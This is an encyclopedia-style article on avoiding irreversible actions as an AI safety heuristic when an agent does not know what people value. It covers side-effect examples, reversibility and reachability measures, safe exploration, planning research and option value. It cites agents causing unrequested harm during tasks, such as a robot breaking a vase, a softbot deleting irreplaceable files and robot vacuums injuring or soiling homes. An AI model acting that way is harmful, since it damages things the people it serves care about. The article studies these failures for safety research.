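# Avoiding irreversible actions as a substitute for knowing what people value

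## The problem of unstated cautions

Avoiding irreversible actions is a proposed safety rule for artificial agents, which are robots and programs that choose their own actions to complete a task. People who set an agent a task seldom list everything it should leave alone, and often could not if they tried. The agent makes up for the missing list by avoiding actions it cannot undo. Whether it can undo an action depends on how the world works, which a machine can learn by watching and trying more easily than it can learn what people care about. Roboticists tested the idea on small robots in the 2000s, and AI safety researchers took it up about ten years later.

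The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The robot has learned its task correctly, but its designer wrote an objective that covers only the box. Breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward, so even a tiny saving of time favours knocking it over. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change that the agent causes and that its task did not require.

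A second example shows why the last part of that definition matters. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the vase with the eggs in an omelette. A robot can no more restore a broken egg than a broken vase. But the robot with the box can avoid breaking anything by taking slightly longer, whereas a cooking robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, however long it takes. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, therefore does not count the broken eggs as a side effect. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the robot from making an omelette, even when someone wants one.

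### Why a list of prohibitions runs out

A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can subtract points for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues grant this, but point out that the robot might cause other harm the designer didn't foresee, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Similarly, a program that removes a computer virus might delete files nobody told it to keep.

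*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, collects cases from products already on sale. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. Another, in South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard that came to light only after the machines went on sale in Asia. Written rules can also be too strict. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move, until someone added the information that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. A full list of cautions would be long, but the bigger problem is that whoever writes it has to foresee both the accidents and the exceptions.

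Both Amodei and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues connect the difficulty with an older one in artificial intelligence, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two formulas. In one, painting an object gives it a new colour, and in the other, moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints an object blue and then carries it to the garden. The two formulas alone do not imply that the object is still blue there, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious remedy is to add formulas, called frame axioms, that state what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost MN frame axioms.

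Logicians dealt with this problem by adopting a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Making this precise required new kinds of logic, in which a later fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, but the encyclopedia's entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved. General measures of side effects are meant to work in a similar way. The designer would write a single default instead of a separate caution for every pairing of a task with something worth protecting, and the task would determine the exceptions.

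The parallel is limited because the law of inertia is a claim about what happens. A robot that wrongly assumes a spoon stayed in the cupboard can look and correct itself, but it can't check a default about what it *should* leave alone in the same way, because looking at the room will not reveal whether anybody minds a change. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised another difficulty that applies to both. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Flipping the switch then changes an astronomical number of things, so the rule that most actions leave most things unchanged holds only if somebody has chosen a sensible set of properties to consider.

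### Where caution can come from

An agent can get its cautions from rules people write, values it learns from people, or general properties of actions, such as whether it can undo them.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) used written rules to stop planning programs from causing unwanted damage. In their example, a user orders a "softbot", a software robot, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of constraint to prevent this. A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as that every file is either still on the disk or saved on tape. If deleting a paper would violate this condition, the planner must either copy the paper to tape first or give up the deletion. If no safe plan remains, it refuses the order. A *restore* constraint is weaker: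 the agent may violate the condition while it works but should restore it at the end, for example by recompressing the files it had to open. A direct order takes priority over a restore constraint.

The user supplies all of these conditions, so human values enter explicitly, and the agent works out which actions would violate them. Weld and Etzioni found that tidying up was usually easy in the cases they examined. One reason they gave, which later work would rely on, was that "most actions are reversible", partly because people have arranged their surroundings that way, with dishwashers and undo commands. They also already used the omelette example, and asked how many eggs the cook must break, given that some must be broken. Later versions tend to omit that question.

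If an agent can learn from people, they do not have to write everything down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the approaches Amodei and colleagues list, an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. Amodei and colleagues saw avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and noted that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. On that view, the real solution is for agents to learn what people value, though in 2016 they thought practical systems that do this were a long way off. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe why this learning is hard. Feedback takes up people's time, and it can be biased or arrive late. An agent may also detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are unwelcome.

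A robot can choose actions by their general properties, such as whether they can be undone, without anyone writing rules for it or teaching it. In 2006 the roboticists Adam Eppendahl and Maarja Kruusmaa reported that a robot that suppresses irreversible actions comes to avoid obstacles. In *Don’t Do Things You Can’t Undo*, Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) conjectured that the most undesirable actions, those that damage the robot or its surroundings, are typically irreversible. They proposed that one abstract principle could replace separate routines against collisions, falls and so on.

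One experiment used a Khepera, a cylindrical robot about 7 centimetres across with a ring of eight proximity sensors. The robot began with a model in which each movement had an opposite that cancelled it, as a step back cancels a step forward. It tested the model by making a movement, then its supposed opposite, and comparing its sensor readings before and after. When the robot had bumped into an object and pushed it, the readings no longer matched, because an object that had been 8 units away might now be 10 units away. The robot received no collision signal, but the reversals that failed were generally those that involved a collision.

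For comparison, Kruusmaa and colleagues trained a second learner on the same movements with an explicit penalty of 5 points for each collision. When the robot only drove back and forth, both learners reached about 80 per cent correct predictions of collisions within 200 to 300 steps. With turning allowed, both took roughly 2,000 steps to settle. Neither learner steered the robot, so the experiment tested how well they predicted collisions, not how they would act. The robot was also in a small pen, where it could do little harm except by bumping into things. With only wheel counters, it would have classed every movement as reversible, including collisions. Pushing an object registered as a change only because the researchers chose to add proximity readings. When the wheels got stuck on the uneven floor, the reversibility learner predicted no problem, because a robot that cannot move always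 ends up where it started.

Amodei and colleagues gave the wider problem its current name, "avoiding negative side effects", and made it one of five research problems on accidents in machine learning. They first suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, not only irreversible change, while leaving the agent free to have the effects its task needs. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, included one in which the agent must push a box out of its way. The short route leaves the box where the agent can never retrieve it, while the longer route lets the agent move it back. The paper also mentions adding a term to the objective to discourage irreversible actions, and reports promising results on toy problems.

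### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. The room with the vase is enough to introduce its terms, which follow the definitions in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

At each step the environment is in some *state*, s. For the vase room, the state might include the positions of the robot and the box and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an *action*, a, such as a step forward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A step into the vase almost surely leads to a state where the vase is broken. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, π, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each step the agent receives a number called the *reward*, r. Suppose it is 1 for delivering the box and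 0 otherwise. One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This sum is the *return*. Murphy gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if the agent reaches it in 15 steps, and 0.99¹⁷, or 0.84, if it needs 17. If the straight path through the vase takes 15 steps and the path around it takes 17, the robot has to choose between 0.86 and 0.84.

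The *value function* V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. At the point where the two paths divide, under the best policy for each, going straight on has a Q-value of 0.86 and going round has 0.84. The robot goes straight on, and breaks a vase for a gain of 0.02. ("Value" in these terms means expected reward. It has nothing to do with what people value, unless the reward happens to reflect it.)

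An agent can learn Q-values without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

A small *penalty*, meaning an amount subtracted from the task reward, would be enough to save the vase. The robot would take the detour if the penalty for breaking the vase amounted to more than about 0.02 at the fork. The same penalty would not stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette that earns it a full point. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this difference to tell wanted from unwanted breakage.

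### What "knowledge-free" means

Reversibility is a knowledge-free guide to caution in the sense that it does not depend on a reward function that records what people want. Judging whether an agent can undo an action requires only the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. If two households have identical vases, one an heirloom and the other due for the bin, a knowledge-free measure must give the same result for breaking either, because the households differ only in what their members care about.

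An agent that avoids irreversible actions instead of learning what people value still needs knowledge of the world. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) notes that estimating whether an action is reversible requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics. The agent has to learn that glass shatters and does not reassemble, or its designer has to supply that fact. The agent also needs to know its own abilities. Kruusmaa and colleagues count falling down the stairs as irreversible for a robot that does not know how to climb back up.

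Some researchers doubt that an agent can be cautious without any knowledge of what people value. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an agent must understand the value of everything around it, relative to the importance of its objective, to avoid negative side effects. It is acceptable to knock over a vase while saving a life, but not an inhabited building. This objection concerns how an agent weighs side effects more than how it measures them, since an agent could correctly classify both acts as irreversible and still have no grounds for treating them differently.

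Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on the vase and the omelette, takes a position between the two. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", because a general heuristic such as low impact might be easier to capture than everything humans want and might still prevent catastrophes. But she thought it probably impossible to build a measure of impact that is both useful and independent of values. She cited an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody cares about the spill unless the water is special in some way, and the measure needs information about human preferences to tell the cases apart. Krakovna said this information could enter through the representation over which the measure is defined, or through the weights it puts on the options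 that remain within reach.

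## What makes an action reversible

The Khepera robot tested whether a movement was reversible by making one opposite movement. That test is narrower than the everyday meaning of "reversible". A person who steps outside and is locked out can't step back in, but may still get in by walking round the house. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) counts an action as reversible if any sequence of further actions leads back to the original state. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, because a way back may work only some of the time.

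### The degree of reversibility

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s. The degree of reversibility of a is the highest probability, over all the policies the agent could follow afterwards, that it returns to s. Grinsztajn and colleagues define it with a limit of K steps and without a limit:

φ_K(s, a) = sup_π P(the agent returns to s within K steps, if it takes a and then follows π)

φ(s, a) = sup_π P(the agent ever returns to s, if it takes a and then follows π)

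Here sup_π means the highest value that any policy π reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. Values in between occur only when outcomes are uncertain, because if every action has one certain result, a way back either exists or doesn't.

In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a warehouse keeper can push boxes but not pull them, undoing a single push can take many moves. In an example from Grinsztajn and colleagues, the player pushes a box against a wall. To undo this, the player has to push the box left, walk round it, push it down and walk back to the starting position, which takes at least 17 moves. The K steps include the original push, so the push can't be undone within 17 steps (φ₁₇ = 0) but can be within 18 (φ₁₈ = 1). With no limit on steps, the push is fully reversible.

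In another example, a robot has rolled down a ramp, and each attempt to climb back succeeds half the time. If a failed attempt tips it over for good, the degree of reversibility is 0.5. If the robot only slides to the bottom and can try again, the probability that n attempts in a row fail is 0.5ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so the degree is 1. A limit on steps gives a value in between. If each attempt takes one step, φ₄ allows three attempts and equals 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875.

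These definitions assume the agent acts in the best possible way. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define a version, φ_π(s, a), for an agent that follows one fixed policy π, and its value can be far lower. A Sokoban player who picks one of four directions at random at each move has about a 1 in 17 billion chance of playing any particular sequence of 17 moves. Methods that learn reversibility from an agent's experience start from the fixed-policy version, because that experience includes only what the agent did.

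### Reachability and the time a return takes

The 17-move return and a one-move return both have a degree of 1. To tell them apart, a measure has to take account of time. Krakovna and colleagues do this with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and E is the average over chance. The discount factor γ applies only to reachability and can differ from the one for the task's rewards. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and γᴺ is 0. With γ = 0.99, the return from the Sokoban push has a reachability of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

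Without discounting, R is the highest probability of ever arriving. As γ approaches 1, γᴺ approaches 1 if the agent ever arrives, however large N is, and stays at 0 if it never does. The average of γᴺ therefore approaches the probability of arriving. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the result still holds when the best policy changes with γ. The degree of reversibility is therefore the undiscounted reachability of s, averaged over the states that might follow the action.

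When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can work out R one step at a time:

R(x; y) = γ max_a Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y), with R(y; y) = 1

For the robot that can keep trying the ramp, this gives R = 0.99 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × R), so R is about 0.98. The table compares this with other ways of getting back.

| Way back | Degree of reversibility | Reachability at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 moves, certain to work | 1 | 0.843 |
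| Attempts that work half the time, without limit | 1 | 0.980 |
| One attempt that works nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.891 |
| One attempt that works half the time | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Discounted reachability is higher for a single attempt to return that works nine times in ten than for a certain return that takes 17 moves. It therefore ranks a one-in-ten chance of permanent loss as less serious than a slow return. That ranking may suit a robot that has to work quickly with nothing fragile nearby, but not one carrying an heirloom. The choice of γ determines the ranking without taking either situation into account.

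### Back to the start, back one step, or back to anywhere

The degree of reversibility concerns whether the agent can return to the state it has just left. A safety rule could instead require that the agent be able to return to its starting state, or that it be able to reach every state.

If the outcome of every action is certain, these requirements are largely equivalent. An agent that takes only reversible steps can undo them one by one back to the start, and an agent that can get back to the start can repeat its route to any state along the way. A reversible action doesn't put any state out of reach, because the agent can undo it and then go wherever it could have gone before.

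When outcomes are uncertain, a sequence of steps can be less reversible than each step in it. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a degree of reversibility of 0.9, and any failed attempt to undo one is final. A rule that allows every step with a degree of at least 0.9 would allow all ten. If the agent has to undo them one at a time, its chance of getting back to the start is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

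The requirements also differ after the first irreversible step. Once a cooking robot has broken an egg, it can't return to its starting state, so a rule that it must be able to return there can no longer be used to tell careful cooking from careless cooking. Dropping a plate would still break a rule that the robot must be able to return to the state it was in just before each action.

An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so every action in it is reversible. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes such an environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Many algorithms for exploration, in which an agent tries unfamiliar actions to learn what they do, assume that their environment is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break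 before the agent had explored much. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own.

### Exploring without losing the way home

Moldovan and Abbeel do not require the whole environment to be ergodic. They require the agent to keep a way back to a home state, s₀, with at least a probability δ that the user chooses. Suppose somebody recalls the helicopter at an unannounced time T, when it is in state S_T. The policy it followed until then, π_o, is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

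E[P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T under π_r)] ≥ δ

The average covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. With δ = 0.98, the helicopter must have at least a 98 per cent chance of getting home when the recall comes.

Moldovan and Abbeel use counterexamples to show that simpler constraints are not sufficient. Putting certain states off limits doesn't work because the danger may depend on how often the agent visits a state. In one small environment, a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and a policy that is certain to end in a trap start with the same step. Knowing that a way back exists is also not enough if the agent doesn't know which of two routes is the right one.

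The agent also cannot average over its uncertainty and then plan as if the average were the real environment. Suppose the only way home leads through a gate that either always opens or never does, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. In the averaged environment, the gate opens half the time, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually get through, like the robot on the ramp. But in the real environment, the agent has an even chance of never getting home.

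Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a journey home. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "X or Y or not Z", and solving it means finding out whether all the conditions can be true at once. In the matching environment, the way home has one crossing for each condition, with a stepping stone for each alternative. A stone lets the agent pass only if its alternative is true, and the agent doesn't know which ones are. The agent has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safe policies would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

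Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter constraint that it can check efficiently. It plans in the averaged environment but subtracts an amount for each uncertain transition, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of return. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps this bound at δ or above. The agent can be more cautious than necessary as a result. In one grid, the algorithm overestimated the agent's 0.2 chance of being stranded by a factor of two.

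Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the algorithm on grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5, where the agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. An ordinary explorer went down into places it couldn't leave. In randomly generated grids, the agent with the safety constraint uncovered a larger share of the squares, because a stuck agent learns nothing more.

The second test simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel scored the rover by how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With the constraint, it scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Planning each step took about 5 to 11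 seconds with the constraint and 1.6 seconds without it. A rover that planned in the averaged environment, without the correction for uncertainty, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

These simulations cover a single site, but they show that a constraint on return can help exploration as well as safety. The results also depend heavily on δ. The rover that was allowed a 30 per cent risk of not getting home learned almost five times as much as the one allowed 2 per cent. Somebody has to decide how much a better map is worth compared with a lost rover, and that can't be worked out from the terrain.

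*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives similar guarantees with less computation. The algorithm starts from points already known to be safe and explores outwards, but it works only where the outcome of each action is certain.

### Undoing actions in automated planning

Researchers have also studied reversibility in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Planners describe an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and by its effects. These descriptions usually don't include probabilities.

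Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, wanted agents to be able to back out of a plan that had gone wrong. Their example is a shopper who notices the wrong milk in her cart, puts it back and carries on with her list. They define a reverse plan for an action as a sequence of further actions that always leads back to the state before that action. In a world of toy blocks, an agent can undo throwing a block, wherever it lands, by carrying it back. One carry can also undo a series of throws and carries. Some reverse plans work only under a condition. If the agent can carry a block only from a named place, the plan fails when the block has landed somewhere else.

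Whether an action counts as reversible depends on which actions the designer includes. In another example, an agent can put a puppy into water or dry it with a towel, but has no action for taking it out of the water. Putting the puppy into water is therefore irreversible under that description.

*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) distinguishes actions that an agent can undo in some states from *universally* reversible actions, which it can undo in every state where they apply. A universally reversible action is also *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it in all those states. For example, if a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road and can return through C, driving from B to C and then to A brings it back whatever packages it is carrying. If each place has room for only one truck, that return works only when C is free.

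Painting a wall shows why uniformity matters. An agent with every colour of paint can restore any earlier colour, so painting the wall white is reversible in every state. But no single sequence of actions restores the old colour both when it was red and when it was blue, so the agent needs a record of it. The degree of reversibility doesn't account for this need, because it uses the best policy for each state s, as if the agent knew which state to return to. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) say that undoing differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown.

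Deciding whether an action is reversible is in general as hard as planning. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that for reverse plans of moderate length, it is even harder than finding an ordinary plan of moderate length. Chrpa and colleagues found that when an action is both universally and uniformly reversible, a program has to consider only the variables in the action's preconditions. For example, it can look for a way to return a truck without keeping track of the packages. For general rules, such as driving from any place to any other, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some questions about reversibility have no algorithm that can answer them in every case.

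When an action has several possible outcomes with unknown probabilities, planners cannot calculate a degree of reversibility. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, uses two grades instead. An action is weakly reversible if, after each outcome, the agent might be able to return to the state it started from. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a policy that guarantees its return, assuming that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its outcomes. Rolling down the ramp is strongly reversible if the robot can keep trying to climb back up, but only weakly reversible if a failed climb is final.

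### Reversible by whom, at what cost and back to what

Anyone who calls an action reversible should say who would reverse it. Under the definitions above, an action is reversible only if the agent can reverse it without help. A crash is therefore irreversible for the helicopter, even though a mechanic with spare parts might repair it.

What the agent loses in getting back to an earlier state also matters. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability counts the time this takes but not the loss, so R is still 0.99 if the agent can get back in one step that carries a large negative reward. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures the cost directly. In its example of an online shopping agent, returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart for 1. To undo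 an order and get the item back in the cart, it must cancel the order, search for the item and add it, at a cost of 3. If the item has already shipped, the agent must return it instead of cancelling the order, and the cost rises to 12.

Those figures assume that the item is still available. If it sells out just before the agent adds it, the agent has to search again, and this could happen any number of times. The agent is sure to succeed eventually, but the cost and time have no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks and certified 900 as at least weakly reversible. For 383 of these, they found a way back with a limited worst-case cost. For another 506, they found one that was certain to succeed but had no limit on its cost, although 504 of those actions came from a single benchmark. They certified 158 actions as irreversible and could not classify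 the other 813.

A claim that an action is reversible therefore needs to specify how likely the reversal is, by when it would happen, and what resources it would take. A return that is certain in the long run may be useless to a helicopter low on fuel. For such cases, Moldovan and Abbeel's method can also require the agent to get home within a fixed number of steps.

Finally, a claim that an action is reversible should specify what the agent would return to. In a large environment, it may never reach exactly the same state again. Krakovna and colleagues offer a measure of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close. A state at distance d from the target counts as e⁻ᵈ, so an exact match counts as 1 and a state at distance 1 as about 0.37. Someone has to choose the distance measure, as well as the state description that determines which situations count as the same. A refund after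 a cancelled order restores the customer's money but not the earlier state, so *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) classes it as compensation and scores it separately from a true reversal. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues) also tests whether an agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the one it left. That test accepts more actions, but it needs a ranking of states, which a test for exact return does not.

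## The argument for avoiding irreversible actions when values are unknown

An agent that doesn't know what people value has no ranking of states to work from. Supporters of avoiding irreversible actions think it can still be careful. Their case rests on four premises, which they seldom set out together:

1. Serious mistakes are mostly ones that nobody can undo.
2. People will notice a reversible mistake and correct it cheaply.
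3. Whether an agent can undo an action is a fact about the world, which it can learn without knowing what people want.
4. The world stays acceptable if the agent holds back from irreversible steps.

If all four are true, an agent can prevent most serious mistakes by avoiding actions it can't undo. People will correct the mistakes it still makes, and they will lose little because of its caution.

### The case for each premise

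The best reason to expect serious mistakes to be irreversible is that permanence makes a harm worse. Suppose a mistake does 1 unit of harm a day, and each day's harm counts for 0.99 times as much as the day before's. The total is about 6.8 if someone corrects the mistake after a week, but 100 if nobody can ever correct it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier. It matters little when the harm is small, and he points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. To refute the premise, a critic would have to find many harms that are severe while they last but leave no lasting damage, as some kinds of pain do.

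The case for the second premise is that a reversible mistake leaves people free to respond when they see it. If a robot puts a chair in the wrong place, its owner can move it back, and the robot didn't need to know beforehand where she wanted it. The premise fails if people notice too late. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes where nutrients from sewage feed algae. Stopping the sewage doesn't restore the lake right away, because the nutrients are now in the algae, which sink to the bottom and recycle them. The lake trout may recover if people act early, though perhaps only after many years and not completely, but if people wait a few more years, another species may replace the trout permanently.

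Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, offers the best case for the third premise, although it discusses side effects in general. A list of bad effects is bound to be complicated, because "bad" depends on human values, and the list becomes less complete as an agent gains new abilities. Having few side effects might be a much simpler idea that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. Reversibility looks simpler still, since it depends only on which states can lead to which others. The premise would be false if two people could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether an agent had undone its action, because one cared about a difference the other ignored.

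Arbital's entry also warns that values may be hard to leave out altogether. Suppose an AI system is told to paint all cars pink. Its users want people to notice the new colour, but they don't want paint made of tiny machines that go on copying themselves after the cars are done. People noticing the colour and machines copying themselves are both further effects of completing the task. The obvious way to tell them apart is by how people feel about them, but a measure that relied on this would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

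The fourth premise holds when an agent that doesn't act leaves people roughly where they would have been without it, still able to act themselves or tell the agent to go ahead. It fails when something will be lost for good unless the agent acts. Fisher and Hanemann built their model around this possibility, which they call a "sin of omission". For example, a public authority that delays controlling pollution in a lake may find that the lake can no longer recover.

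### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Environmental economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s and can quantify the benefit of waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect a decision to go ahead with a project. In its example, the authorities must choose between keeping a redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. If they don't yet know what the forest is worth, they should count losing the choice as one of the costs of logging. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue the forest and be too ready to cut it down.

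The benefit of keeping the choice open is called *option value*. (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on people's dislike of risk.) Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. The planner can develop the land now or leave it, and learns the true benefits at the start of the second period. Development in the first period is permanent. The option value is the difference between two averages:

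option value = E[max(keep, develop)] − max(E[keep], E[develop])

The first term is the average result if the planner learns the truth and then picks the better alternative. The second is the result if the planner has to pick whichever alternative looks better on average.

The same calculation works for a household robot. Suppose the robot could gain 10 by destroying an old object, perhaps because it needs the space. The object has a 0.1 probability of being worth 80 to somebody, and is otherwise worth nothing. The robot can act at once or wait, which reduces the payoff by 1.

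| What the robot does | Result if the object is worthless (0.9) | Result if it is worth 80 (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys it now | 10 | −70 | 2 |
| Never destroys it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, learns the truth, then decides | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then destroys it | 9 | −71 | 1 |

The robot would average 9 if it learned the truth and 2 if it did not, before subtracting any loss from waiting, so the option value is 7. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it loses less than that. Fisher shows that option value can never be negative. Someone who learns more can still do what they would have done anyway, so the information can't make the decision worse. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the robot in the table considers only averages.

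The table also shows that refusing forever is a poor substitute for waiting. A robot that never destroys the object averages 0, which is less than it would get by destroying it immediately. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same comparison for a forest that might become farmland. A government that waits can still preserve the forest later, so unless waiting causes separate losses, it is never worse than committing to preserve the forest forever. Waiting is better if the forest might turn out to be worth less than the farm. An absolute ban on irreversible actions is such a commitment, so it gives up the flexibility that option value measures.

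A case from Mexico shows that people can learn something of great value about a place before it is developed. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) reports that a wild grass related to corn was discovered in a remote area where development was planned. The grass is perennial, whereas farmers have to plant corn every year. A successful hybrid could save American farmers about $150 per hectare on 28 million hectares, or roughly $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural. But nobody could have included the grass in a calculation before it was discovered, and development would have removed the chance to discover it.

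### Caution needs a source of learning

With the numbers in the table, the robot gains 6 by waiting if it learns what the object is worth and loses 1 if it doesn't, so waiting beats acting at once only if the chance of learning the truth is more than one in seven. Fisher makes the same point about investment in general, that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision-maker expects to learn in the meantime. In most of these economic models, information arrives over time or from separate research, whatever the planner does. A robot can't count on that. It could stand beside an heirloom for a year without finding out that it was one, unless somebody told it or it learned in some other way what the family cared about.

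Sometimes waiting doesn't help because people can learn what they need to know only by taking the irreversible step. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the economic case for delay can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Similarly, a cook may have to use up some eggs to find out whether the guests like omelettes.

When an agent can consult someone, reversibility can help it decide what to ask about. Arbital suggests that a general measure of impact could sort a plan's effects by size, even if it can't separate good effects from bad ones. The operators could then hear about all the large effects before the agent proceeds. The US National Environmental Policy Act already works somewhat like this. It requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitments of resources that a proposed action would involve.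 It doesn't forbid those commitments, but it makes officials consider them while they can still choose. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the broader principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

So avoiding irreversible actions postpones the need to know what people value, but doesn't remove it. An agent needs some of that knowledge even to decide whether to wait. The figures of 80 and 0.1 in the example are estimates of how much somebody might care about the object and how likely that is. If the probability is 0.01 instead, destroying the object at once averages 9.2, while waiting and learning the truth averages 8.9. Destroying it is now the better choice, even though it is still impossible to restore. An agent that knows only about reversibility can tell that information might be useful, but not whether it is worth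 waiting for.

The few attempts to measure option value leave its practical importance unclear. Bulte and colleagues (2002), cited by the OECD, studied tropical forests in Costa Rica and found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for acting at once, instead of taking a year to learn more about the benefits, was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. The Costa Rican result counts more against using caution as a substitute for knowing what people value, because the amount of forest worth keeping depended mostly on the valuations.

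### Is everything irreversible?

Sunstein objects that, strictly speaking, every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If a government builds a highway in May, it can remove the road later, but it can't put the land to another use in that May. Delay has permanent effects too, since postponing an oil project in Alaska for five years means that people don't have the oil when they otherwise would have. Any act therefore counts as irreversible if it is described narrowly enough.

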